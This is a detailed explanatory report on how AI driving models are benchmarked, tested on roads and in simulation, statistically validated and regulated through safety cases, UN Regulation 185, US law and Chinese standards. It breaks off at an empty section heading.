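In a closed-loop test, the model's output affects its next input. The simulator moves the car along the chosen path, draws the new view and lets other road users react, so a drift of 17 centimetres a second becomes visible. Bench2Drive, a common academic test of this kind, has 220 short routes in a simulator called CARLA.

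Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but runs over one pedestrian therefore scores higher (50) than a car that stops safely after 45% of the route (45). The score is useful for comparing models but does not measure safety.

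SafeDrive, one of the models in the Bosch comparison, came third of eight on NAVSIM and had the best results for avoiding collisions, but came fifth in simulated driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for driving too slowly, which is doubtful because they also say that the scoring protocol for this comparison counts slowness separately.

Closed-loop tests can take hours per model, and results vary between runs. Simulated pedestrians may also look or behave differently from real ones. *DriveE2E* (2025) replays the recorded movements of real road users around a simulated car to make the traffic more realistic. But these road users don't react to the car under test, so if it brakes where the original car did not, a recorded vehicle may drive into it.

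### Safe2Drive

A model can also get a high closed-loop score because the routes are easy. Sahu, Panda and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safe2Drive* with 100 new scenarios, built on Bench2Drive's scoring software and set in virtual towns that the models had already trained on. Of these, 75 are work zones, with lane changes, merges and detours laid out to a state transport authority's guidelines. Another 10 involve pedestrians, who mostly step out in front of the car. In the remaining 15, something blocks the view of a vulnerable road user, such as a child behind a bus.

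Two academic models, LEAD and SimLingo, were tested without retraining. LEAD uses cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. SimLingo is a small vision-language-action model that uses only cameras. LEAD's driving score fell from 94.7 on Bench2Drive to 40.0 in this test, and SimLingo's fell from 85.1 to 41.0.

| Scenario | Routes | Routes with a collision, LEAD | Routes with a collision, SimLingo |
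|---|---|---|---|
| Work zones | 75 | 27 (36%) | 34 (45%) |
| Pedestrians stepping out | 10 | 7 (70%) | 5 (50%) |
| Hidden road users | 15 | 9 (60%) | 6 (40%) |
| All | 100 | 43 | 45 |

Both models had trouble in work zones when barrels and cones marked a path that differed from the painted lanes. SimLingo hit fixed objects on 48% of routes on stormy nights, compared with 18% on clear days.

In one stormy-night scenario, a child runs across the road. The child was in LEAD's camera view for 1.2 seconds before the collision. In that time the car alternated between braking and accelerating, and it hit the child at 20.7 km/h. SimLingo had the child in view for only 0.65 seconds and hit the child at 35.9 km/h. A car at that speed covers about 6.5 metres in 0.65 seconds, so SimLingo probably could not have stopped on a wet road. But half a second of firm braking would have reduced the impact speed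 by roughly 10 km/h, and a more cautious driver would have approached more slowly.

LEAD ran red lights on three routes, all in clear daylight. SimLingo did so on six, four of them in clear daylight, so poor visibility cannot explain most of these violations. The numbers are too small to support the stronger suggestion from Sahu and colleagues that the models handle signals worse by day than at night.

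They also propose a stricter score, with extra penalties for hitting cones, failing to slow before a collision and driving jerkily. LEAD gets 11.9 on it and SimLingo 15.3.

Safe2Drive is good evidence that a model can excel on a standard benchmark and fail at ordinary hazards. It is weaker evidence about cars on sale, because it didn't test any carmaker's model. Production models train on far more real driving, and production cars have separate emergency braking. A carmaker could show how its own model performs by running it on comparable scenarios and publishing the results.

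### Simulators that are themselves learned

Building virtual towns by hand takes engineers a long time, and they can include only the hazards they think of. A world model, which is a neural network that predicts how a scene will develop, can generate what the car's sensors would record. With one, developers can start with a real drive and change the weather, the time of day or the behaviour of another vehicle.

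Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes three models built from one large foundation model. The Driver chooses the path, the Simulator generates camera and lidar data for the Driver to react to, and the Critic looks for poor driving in the results. Waymo distils smaller versions of all three, because the large ones are too slow to run in a car or to simulate hundreds of millions of miles.

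When the Critic flags poor driving on a real trip, Waymo generates better alternatives and trains the Driver on them. It then tests the new version in simulation and has the Critic check the fix. Waymo releases the new version only after using its safety framework to confirm "the absence of unreasonable risk", but the post gives no pass marks for that decision.

The main difficulty with a learned simulator is knowing when its predictions are reliable. Guan and colleagues warn that a world model's predictions can be badly calibrated in rare cases, which testers most want to examine. Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic could also share a blind spot because they derive from the same foundation model. If that model learned too little about how people move on crutches, the Simulator might generate unrealistic pedestrians, the Driver might handle them well, and the Critic might flag no problem.

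Waymo has some protection against this. A separate validation layer in the car checks each path before the car follows it, and Waymo keeps gathering evidence from real trips. Waymo writes that no amount of simulation can replicate the range of situations its cars encounter when driving fully autonomously.

### From customers' cars to public roads

In silent running, also called shadow mode, a carmaker installs a new model in customers' cars without connecting it to the steering or brakes. The model receives live sensor data and plans a path while the driver, or an older version of the software, controls the car. If the planned path differs sharply from how the car is being driven, the car can save a recording and send it to the maker. A large fleet will come across rare hazards, such as a fallen ladder or an overturned lorry, much sooner than a few dozen test cars.

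Silent running has the same weakness as replay, since the model's choices never affect what happens next. If the model would have braked but the driver did not, the recording cannot show whether braking would have prevented a crash or caused a rear-end collision. The carmaker can test this by putting the recorded scene into a simulator, but must then decide how far to trust the simulator.

On a closed track, testers can put a real car in front of a child-sized dummy without endangering anyone. They can also measure how hard the car brakes on a wet surface, and repeat the test on the next version. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose that an outside body run a set of these tests, similar to a human driving test, with easy and hard versions of each manoeuvre. They cite a finding that over 90%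 of automated vehicles' crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, so basic skills deserve as much attention as rare hazards. But a track has little traffic, and a developer who knows which tests will be used can train the model for them.

In the last stage before release, the model drives on public roads with a trained safety driver, who takes over when necessary. Testers count these interventions, along with collisions and near misses. The number of interventions depends on the driver as well as the model, because a nervous driver intervenes earlier than a relaxed one. Testers also can't see what the model would have done after the driver took over, though developers can try to reconstruct it in simulation.

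### How many miles would be enough

Carmakers like to quote test mileage. To find out how much a mileage figure proves, suppose that deaths occur at random at a constant rate *r* per mile. The probability of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, a tester needs this probability to be no more than 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the recent American average, *n* is 3 / 0.000000012, or 250 million miles. A hundred test cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take more than eleven years to drive that far. If one person died during the testing, the requirement would rise to about 395 million miles.

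Even then, the tester would have shown only that the model is probably no worse than the average driver, a benchmark that includes drunk drivers and old cars. Showing that a model is, say, 20% better takes far more driving, which Liu and colleagues estimate at billions of miles.

The calculation also assumes that the model stays the same. If a carmaker drives 250 million miles without a death but uses five successive versions for 50 million miles each, the record of the latest version supports only a limit of 3 / 50 million, or 6 deaths per 100 million miles, which is five times the human average. The earlier miles count only if the new version is at least as safe as the old ones, which is what the test was supposed to establish. Retraining can fix one behaviour but damage another. Carmakers can rerun their stored scenarios on each version to catch known problems, but this does little to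 catch new ones.

The rule of three also applies to events less serious than deaths. Tesla tested its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, in Europe with its own drivers before selling it there. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence in support of European approval, reports roughly 1.0 million miles with no collision caused by FSD. By that rule, the true rate could be as high as 3 collisions per million miles. The dashboard also gives collision rates for ordinary European customers driving Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. At those rates and on the same mix of roads, a million miles would produce about 0.25 major and 0.8 minor collisions, so ordinary owners would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of driving that far without a collision. Tesla's test drivers also drove nearly 2 million miles by hand in Europe without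 a collision.

Mileage accumulates much faster after release. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) reports that owners drove more than 20 million miles a day with FSD in early 2026. At that rate, they would cover 250 million miles in less than two weeks. But the public then shares the road with the version being tested, and the results reflect how the model performs with a human supervising it.

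### Near misses and weighted simulation

Near misses make testing more practical because they are common. As a rough guide, a tester needs 100 events to estimate a rate to within about 20%. If a car brakes in an emergency once every 10,000 miles, a million miles of driving will provide those 100 events. At the average American death rate, it would take more than 8 billion miles to record 100 deaths.

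Tesla reports that automatic emergency braking activates 74% to 84% less often per mile with FSD in North America than when people drive Teslas with active safety features. It also reports 83% to 95% fewer bursts of harsh acceleration and 55% to 75% fewer hard turns.

These comparisons are useful only if fewer near misses mean fewer crashes, which is uncertain for a learned driver. In the Safe2Drive scenario with the child, neither model braked steadily before impact, and SimLingo's run might have looked smooth in a count of hard-braking events. Emergency braking is also an imperfect measure if it relies on the same cameras as the driving model, because an obstacle that both fail to detect will not trigger it. Collision counts are still necessary, though they take longer to build up.

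Because dangerous events are rare, Liu and colleagues also propose making dangerous behaviour more common in simulated traffic than on real roads, then correcting the results for the difference. This method is called importance sampling. If a reckless cut-in happens in 1 of 10,000 real encounters and the simulator stages it in 1 of 10, each resulting crash counts as one-thousandth of a crash. The estimated crash rate is still unbiased, and testers need far fewer simulated miles. But the correction depends on knowing how often drivers cut in recklessly on real roads, and any error in that number carries over into the result.

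### What carmakers publish about their tests

Among the carmakers compared here, Tesla has published by far the most detailed figures. Besides mileage and near misses, its European dashboard describes 611 drives on six fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome between June and November 2025. Tesla says it did not train the model on these routes, which it chose for their many difficult features. It split each drive into hundreds of tests, one for each feature such as a traffic light, crossing or roundabout. A test failed if the safety driver had to intervene to keep the car safe or prevent a traffic violation.

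Tesla reports a pass rate above 99% over more than 230,000 tests, with no "safety-critical events". Its counts add up to about 2,270 failed tests in roughly 22,900 kilometres, or about one every 10 kilometres. There may have been fewer interventions than failed tests, because one intervention could count as a failure in both a junction test and a traffic-light test. The car failed 2.5% of traffic-light tests and 7.1% of stop-sign tests. Such rates might be acceptable in a system that a driver must supervise at all times, but not in an unsupervised car.

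The confidence intervals are also calculated as if each test were independent, but the cars passed the same lights and junctions repeatedly, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of tests. The results are strong evidence about those six routes, but less so about the rest of Europe.

Toyota has disclosed more about how it plans to train its driving system than about how well the system drives. According to WardsAuto, the company is building an "active learning loop" that will collect data from millions of vehicles, train and validate models, and send them back to customers, with a developer supervising the process for now. It is testing systems in California, Michigan and Japan, and its professional master drivers help define good driving. Their input could correct a weakness of replay, in which any recorded human can become the standard. The account includes no sample sizes,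 crash rates or human baseline. Toyota also cites its AI Vision Engine's high rank on the MVBench leaderboard, but that benchmark measures how well a model understands video, which is only part of driving.

Rivian's account of its Large Driving Model, covered earlier, deals with training, not testing. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives Li Auto's use of a vision-language model to recognise traffic scenes as an example of industrial practice, and NIO has updated its World Model. Releasing a model shows that a company thought it was ready, but not which tests it passed. To compare Rivian, Li Auto, NIO, XPeng or Xiaomi with Tesla, an outsider would need the mileage and software version behind each figure, a common definition of a collision and a human baseline from similar roads.

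Waymo publishes a description of its method and crash results from cars with nobody at the wheel. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* cites Waymo's figure of 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than the average human driver over 127 million miles. That is only half the mileage that the calculation for deaths requires, but serious injuries are more common, so their rates can be compared after fewer miles. But Tech Brew also quotes David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, who argues that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent human-driven one.

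Outside review is scarce even at companies that specialise in automated driving. Liu and colleagues looked at publications from Waymo, Cruise and Aurora and concluded that the details of the companies' test protocols are largely inaccessible to the public.

### The dispute over Tesla's safety statistics

Tesla's best-known statistic compares FSD with the average American driver. Electrek reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD and one per 660,000 miles for the average driver, an eightfold difference. According to Thai (2026), Tesla claims 5.2 times fewer collisions with FSD than with manual driving in Europe, based on 65 million kilometres in five countries since April 2026.

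A Reuters investigation in May 2026 found that Tesla's method inflated its safety statistics about threefold, according to Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats*. Reuters interviewed eleven traffic-safety researchers as well as former employees. Seven of the nine former data labellers said they would not ride in a Tesla driven by Full Self-Driving, The Next Web (2026) reported. Labellers may see an unusually high share of failures, so their views are better evidence that failures occur than of how often they occur.

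In June, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter in which Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked the American vehicle-safety regulator to examine Tesla's claims. They made four main criticisms:

- Tesla counts its own crashes when an airbag deploys, but its national figure counts crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, many of them milder.
- The average American car is much older than the average Tesla and lacks many modern safety features.
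- Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was active within the five seconds before it, whereas the regulator's reporting rule uses 30 seconds.
- A severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it.

In a published explanation of its method, Tesla says the tow-away data are the closest federal match because police-reported crashes include many minor ones and the fatality database covers only the most severe. It acknowledges that its national estimate relies on unavoidable assumptions. It mainly argues that Teslas using FSD are most fairly compared with Teslas that people drive themselves, since both send data through the same system, and that this comparison also favours FSD.

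That answers the first two criticisms fairly well, but FSD's advantage shrinks from eightfold to about twofold. The 2025 counts in Tesla's dashboard show 382 major collisions in 1.9 billion FSD miles in North America, or one per 5.0 million miles, compared with one per 2.0 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. FSD also covers a larger share of its miles on highways, where collisions are rarer. With manual driving weighted to the same mix of roads, FSD has about half as many major collisions per mile. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, makes a similar correction to Tesla's November 2025 report and gets a factor of 1.8.

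Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, does not accept the smaller figure either. Drivers may turn FSD on in easy conditions and take over in difficult ones, such as glare from the sun. Tesla concedes much of this in the dashboard, where its fleet-wide comparisons do not control for weather, time of day, traffic density or the complexity of the scene. Tesla describes the results as associations, not proof that FSD caused the difference. The five-second window could also affect the comparison. If FSD creates a dangerous situation and the driver crashes ten seconds after taking over, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving. Missing data from severe crashes may affect both groups, so its effect on the comparison is harder to predict.

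The European baseline is even less favourable to FSD. On highways, FSD in North America had 0.118 major collisions per million miles, almost the same as the 0.117 for Europeans driving Teslas with active safety features. On minor local roads, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. FSD did better on the two kinds of road in between. This comparison is also rough because European roads are different, but it shows how much the result depends on which human drivers FSD is compared with.

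A carmaker could resolve more of the dispute by assigning FSD at random, for example by making it available to volunteers on only some of their trips. Independent researchers could then compare all the trips, including those where the driver took over.

Such a trial would still measure the model and a human driver together. Tesla itself argues in the dashboard that FSD's safety comes from driver monitoring, driver education and human takeovers as well as from the model. The collision figures are therefore poor evidence that the model could drive alone. According to Electrek, Elon Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla needed about 10 billion miles of driving data for safe unsupervised driving, after earlier suggesting that 6 billion would be enough. More supervised miles may well help Tesla train a better model, but to show that the model is safe without a supervisor, Tesla needs evidence of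 what would have happened if the supervisor had not stepped in each time.

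## The safety case, and who checks it before a vehicle is sold

After testing, somebody has to decide whether a carmaker's simulation scores, track results and count of interventions show that a car is safe enough to sell. Engineers set out the reasoning in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Under new UN rules, an approval authority will examine the safety case for an automated driving system before the vehicle goes on sale. In the United States, a carmaker can sell the same system without showing its safety case to anyone.

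### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system, for example that a car is acceptably safe on motorways in dry weather. The maker splits this into narrower claims and explains why together they support the broad one. It keeps splitting until each claim is narrow enough to support with evidence, such as a test result or an audit record. The maker also states the context in which the claims apply, because evidence from dry motorways doesn't show that the car is safe in snow.

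In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built such a case for SimLingo, the small VLA also tested with Safe2Drive. SimLingo accepts instructions in words, so a passenger can tell it to do something dangerous. The researchers listed five functions of the system, including reading the camera image and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine driving situations, including overtaking and reversing. They worked out what could happen in each situation if a function failed, and rated how severe, likely and controllable the result would be. From this they wrote two reusable templates, one for arguing that a model rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones.

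The table shows one branch of the argument, down to reversing. The upper rows use the structure and context of the SimLingo case, and the last two are illustrative.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The model is sufficiently safe to use |
| Context | The CARLA simulator, a camera as the sensor, random behaviour by other road users |
| Narrower claim | The model rejects dangerous instructions |
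| Argument | Dangerous instructions can come in any of the nine situations, so the maker takes each in turn |
| Claim for one situation | If a passenger says "reverse" while someone is behind the car, the car stays where it is |
| Evidence | 300 simulated trials with varied people, distances and wording, and no failures |

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. A 1% failure rate may still be far too high. If passengers across a fleet gave such an instruction 10,000 times a year, a car would reverse towards somebody about 100 times a year at that rate.

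A reviewer would also look at the context. If the camera faces forwards, it cannot capture anyone behind the car, so the model must have passed the trials for some other reason, perhaps by rejecting every instruction to reverse. The template for safe instructions would expose this, because the maker would have to show that the car reverses when the way is clear.

Engineers call a reason to doubt a claim a "defeater". SimLingo collided on 45 of the 100 Safe2Drive routes, which is an obvious defeater for the top claim, even inside a simulator. A maker that wants to sell its car has little incentive to search hard for defeaters, and this is the best argument for having an outsider read the safety case.

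### What the engineering standards add

Four documents shape most safety cases for automated cars. They are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which means preventing faults in electronics or software from causing harm. *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), by MISRA, a motor-industry group that writes software guidelines, notes that ISO 26262 requires a safety case argument. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (up to 3), exposure (up to 4) and how hard it would be for people to control (up to 3). The total determines how rigorous the development must be. A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 give levels C, B and A.

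Suppose a fault could make a car reverse into a pedestrian, and engineers rate this hazard 3 for severity, 3 for exposure and 2 for control. The control rating is 2 because an attentive driver could brake. The ratings add up to 8, which is level B. Without a driver, the control rating rises to 3, which raises the total to 9 and the hazard to level C.

This standard fits learned models poorly because a model can steer into a cyclist while every chip and line of code works as designed. Some of the usual software checks are also nearly meaningless for these models. Testers normally measure how much of the code their tests have run, but a typical neural network runs almost all its code on every image, so one photograph of an empty car park could give nearly full coverage.

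ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a fault, such as when low sun dazzles a camera or a driver misuses a system in a foreseeable way. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour. They sort scenarios as safe or hazardous, and known or unknown, and try to shrink the hazardous groups. They can often work out a hand-built module's triggers from its design, but they mostly have to find a learned model's triggers by testing, and look again after each retraining.

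ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds a process for AI components. Developers set safety requirements for the component, specify and check its training data, analyse its errors and monitor it in use. The process is easiest to apply to a component like a pedestrian detector, because a developer can require it to find, say, 99.9% of adults within 50 metres. An end-to-end driving model may have no separate output for pedestrians. Its maker can set requirements for the vehicle's path instead, or train the model to output pedestrian detections as well, but a correct detection doesn't prove that the model used it to choose the path.

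UL 4600, an American standard, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists the topics that a safety case must address, from sensors to maintenance, and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no pass marks for driving. Makers must also reconsider the safety case when the product changes, which is a lot of work for a company that retrains its model every few weeks.

A newer document, ISO/TS 5083, gives guidance on the design, testing and later monitoring of Level 3 and Level 4 systems. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, it exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it came out. Many of the systems now approaching the market are therefore exempt.

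### GM's safety case for testing

In March 2026, GM's *Building the case for AV safety* introduced a public safety report on the company's Supervised Test Operation Safety Case, which concerns the safety of its test fleet on public roads. A separate Product Safety Case will cover the system that GM sells, and GM says lessons from the tests will go into it.

Each test vehicle has a trained driver who can take control at any time, and GM expected to have more than 200 manual and supervised development vehicles on the road soon. Much of the safety case for this kind of testing can depend on the driver. GM needs good evidence that its drivers are well trained, stay alert and can take over quickly enough. With that evidence, it can tolerate a model that makes mistakes.

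The safety case for the product can't rely on that part of the argument, because GM plans to let its customers look away from the road. Even if the published report is entirely sound, it leaves open whether the system can drive by itself. GM also cites more than a million miles across 34 states, but these are little evidence that it can, because people drove those miles to collect data.

### Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

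On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, known as WP.29, adopted two closely related texts on automated driving systems. One, UN Regulation 185, falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's type approvals. The other, Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26), falls under a 1998 treaty that also includes countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States.

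Regulation 185, which covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members on 30 July that it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month.

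Under both texts, a manufacturer must have a safety management system, meaning company processes for finding, controlling and following up risks. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft GTR, says this system must cover the vehicle's whole life and undergo periodic independent audits, internal and external. The manufacturer must also describe the operational design domain, test the driving system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and present a safety case. After sale, it must monitor the vehicles and report certain events to the authorities.

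Under the rules, the system must drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", and its driving "shall not cause a collision". But Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements in them. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, Japan's co-chair told WP.29 that the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

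The authority assesses whether the tests cover enough of the conditions the car will meet, rather than applying a pass mark. Regulation 185, as quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, requires the manufacturer to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage", where ODD stands for operational design domain. The assessor then checks whether the combined results from simulation, track and road tests support the claims in the safety case.

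An authority can reject a safety case for poor coverage, and in that sense coverage is a pass/fail criterion, as Foretellix, which sells testing software, calls it. But the manufacturer proposes both the measure and the target. Suppose one carmaker distinguishes 5 kinds of weather, 4 of lighting, 6 of road and 10 manoeuvres by other drivers. That makes 1,200 combinations, and testing 95% of them means testing 1,140. Another carmaker uses 2, 2, 3 and 5 categories, and tests all 60 combinations. The second carmaker can report 100% coverage after far less testing, so the assessor has to understand the method behind the percentage.

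The assessor can also run confirmatory tests. According to a European Commission proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the assessor may choose scenarios based on the system's description, its safety concept and the claims in the safety case. These tests can be virtual if they are within the simulator's capability. If the assessor uses the manufacturer's own simulator, any mistakes in it carry over to the assessor's results.

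This is why the rules also cover whether simulations are credible. The manufacturer has to show where its simulator is accurate and where it is not, typically by running the same scenario in simulation and on a track and comparing the results. If the real car stops 2 metres short of a dummy and the simulated car stops 5 metres short, a near miss in simulation may be a collision in reality. The EU's existing rules for fully automated vehicles assess a simulator on five properties: capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. Usability includes the training and experience of the people who run the simulator.

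The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most large carmakers in the American market, supported adopting the GTR but called the simulation rules "extremely prescriptive" for extending to the qualifications of individual staff. It also complained that the rules don't define sufficient validation, so a company could face an open-ended duty to test.

The alliance wants measurable results to replace rules about internal processes. This would be an improvement if a good measure existed, but the alliance says a measurable human benchmark is still being researched. The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) agrees that comparison with a hypothetical human is insufficient without objective criteria. Until researchers produce such criteria, the best check available is probably an assessor who examines the process and the argument. A poorly chosen pass mark could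 be worse, because developers would train their models to meet it.

The alliance has a stronger argument about collisions, since a car can't avoid hitting someone who jumps out two metres in front of it. Carmakers also worry about disputes over what "cause" means. Because both texts use freedom from unreasonable risk as their general standard, the alliance suggests applying it to collisions too.

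An October 2026 paper from the UK, which helped write Regulation 185, lists requirements in it that have no matching assessment, and the reverse, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. WP.29 is also preparing a guidance document to help authorities interpret the rules in the same way. Consistency matters because members of the 1958 treaty recognise each other's approvals, so a lenient decision in one country could put cars on the roads of many others. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the guidance's possible adoption date, about two months after the regulation could take effect.

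Despite these weaknesses, Regulation 185 goes further than the AI labs' voluntary commitments by letting an authority outside the company withhold approval if it finds the safety case unconvincing.

### Where end-to-end models fit

None of this was written specifically for end-to-end driving models. In October 2026 Japan presented a paper on them to the UN working group on automated driving. As summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, it credits these models with flexible responses to traffic and a lower dependence on expensive detailed maps. It also sets out three concerns, all of which bear on a safety case:

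- Assessors have limited insight into how the model reaches a decision, so they can't easily check an argument about its reasoning.
- It can be hard to reproduce the model's behaviour, so an authority that repeats a test may get a different result.
- Investigators may not find the root cause of a crash, so the maker may not know which claim in its safety case was wrong.

Japan proposed that the group identify the main issues, discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and then amend the rules if necessary. It did not propose a specific test or limit. A separate UN group is collecting definitions and examples of AI in vehicles for a reference document, which the group plans to submit to WP.29 in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The first approvals under Regulation 185 may therefore come before regulators have agreed on what requirements, if any, to set for end-to-end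 systems.

For carmakers that buy a driving model, the UK and its approval agency have considered whether the supplier could obtain its own approval for the automated driving system, as suppliers already do for lamps and tyres. This would avoid repeating the assessment for every vehicle, but the same GlobalAutoRegs record notes that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. A model that drives one car well could also brake too late in a heavier one, so the paper suggests still validating the system in vehicles.

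### Self-certification in the United States

American carmakers certify their own vehicles to federal standards. These standards must be objective, so they typically cover measurable things such as braking distance or seat belt strength, and no federal standard measures how well a computer drives.

Under this system, Tesla could certify even its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began carrying customers in a small number of Cybercabs in Austin, Texas, and told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that the cars complied with all applicable standards. NHTSA opened an audit query the same day. According to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine the process and technical data behind the certification, including how much Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards do not apply to the car.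 NHTSA estimates that the query covers 1,000 vehicles.

If Tesla is right that the standards do not apply, it doesn't need the usual exemption for vehicles that don't comply, which is limited to 2,500 vehicles a year. The audit is about certification, so Tesla could satisfy NHTSA without proving that the model drives well. The query also covers "related issues", so the agency could ask for more.

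NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. It opened a docket on 31 July 2026 and will accept public comments for a year. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases, safety management systems and testing among the possible chapters, so the guidance could end up resembling GTR 26.

The GTR changes little in American law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that the treaty's members are expected to start a national process for adopting a new GTR. According to the notice, a country that decides it can't incorporate the text only has to notify WP.29 and give the reason. Sidley thinks the United States "almost certainly will not" write the UN text into its regulations.

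### The SELF DRIVE Act

Congress may also require safety cases. Representative Bob Latta introduced the *Safely Ensuring Lives Future Deployment and Research In Vehicle Evolution Act* (SELF DRIVE Act) on 5 February 2026. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* describes the discussion draft released in January, which would require a manufacturer to complete a safety case for each version of an automated driving system and give it to the government on request. The safety case would have to explain, for example, how the system detects pedestrians, recognises the limits of its operational design domain and reaches a safe stop.

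The government would not approve the safety case before sale. NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to issue a standard requiring safety cases. Sidley foresees a problem because federal standards must be objective, but the draft uses words such as "appropriately" and "sufficient". If NHTSA found a safety case inadequate, the manufacturer could argue in court that the standard set no objective test for adequacy.

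Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, opposed the draft before a House subcommittee. In *Center for Auto Safety testimony for Energy and Commerce*, Brooks (2026) compared the safety case to a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in". Consumer Reports, commenting on the draft GTR, raised a similar concern about "unreviewed self-attestations" and called for independent assessment.

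Brooks exaggerates slightly, because NHTSA could demand the safety case at any time. It could also order a recall if it found a defect. But the agency would have to know when to ask, and it might ask only after a crash.

In its comments on the GTR, the carmakers' alliance responded to the demand for outside assessment by arguing that safety assurance depends on judgement whoever does it, and that a third party may lack the technical capacity to assess a driving system across complex real-world scenarios. Lack of capacity is a real problem, since few people outside the companies have built a large driving model. But it is a better reason to train assessors than to do without them, and European authorities will soon have to find some anyway.

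The January draft of the bill would also stop a state from banning the sale of an automated vehicle if its manufacturer had developed a safety case. Companies have long complained that rules differ from state to state, and the alliance says this raises costs and delays deployment. Brooks warns that the draft could override state law on traffic, insurance and liability. Sidley reads it more narrowly. The clause mentions manufacture, sale and import, so a state may still be able to revoke the operating licence of vehicles already in use. Even on that reading, a state could not keep a vehicle off the market once its manufacturer had developed a safety case, even if nobody outside the company had assessed it.

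### China's mandatory standards

China published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new types of car, bus and lorry from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. If the driver doesn't respond to a Level 3 system's request to take over, the car must perform a manoeuvre to minimise the risk.

China took part in the UN negotiations, and its representative told the working party in January that China's national rules build on the draft GTR but add more detailed provisions. The Chinese standard could therefore be a useful test of the alliance's preference for measurable requirements. China's industry ministry proposed a separate mandatory standard for driver assistance in September 2025 and planned to apply it to new vehicle types from 2027.

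### The gap at Level 2

Regulation 185, GTR 26, GB 44721 and the SELF DRIVE Act do not cover Level 2 driver assistance, even though large driving models already steer Level 2 cars on public roads.

Brooks calls this the "Level 2 Loophole". He says Level 2 systems have been implicated in far more American deaths and injuries over the past decade than Levels 3 to 5 combined. There are also far more Level 2 cars, so the comparison does not prove they are more dangerous per mile. A carmaker in the United States can avoid a future federal safety case by keeping the human responsible, even if its model makes almost every driving decision.

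The gap is smaller in Europe. UN Regulation 171, which entered into force on 22 September 2024 (UNECE, 2024), requires type approval for driver assistance systems. An authority audits the manufacturer's documentation and has the car tested, and the system must monitor whether the driver is paying attention. But because the driver remains responsible, the manufacturer does not have to show that the model could drive safely alone.

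Tesla needed an additional approval route for FSD because some of the system's features go beyond the existing rules. Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law lets a national authority approve a new technology that conflicts with those rules if the manufacturer proves it is at least as safe as the rules require. The first approval is provisional and applies only in that country, though other member states can accept it. The European Commission then decides whether to authorise EU-wide approval. Tesla applied through the Dutch authority, RDW, and European customers have been using FSD since April 2026.

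The outcome depends on what counts as equivalent. Tesla's evidence dashboard compares a supervised model with a human driving alone. That may be enough for driver assistance, where the human is part of the system being approved, but it would not satisfy Regulation 185, which requires the manufacturer to make a safety case for the model without the human.

### Re-approving a changed model

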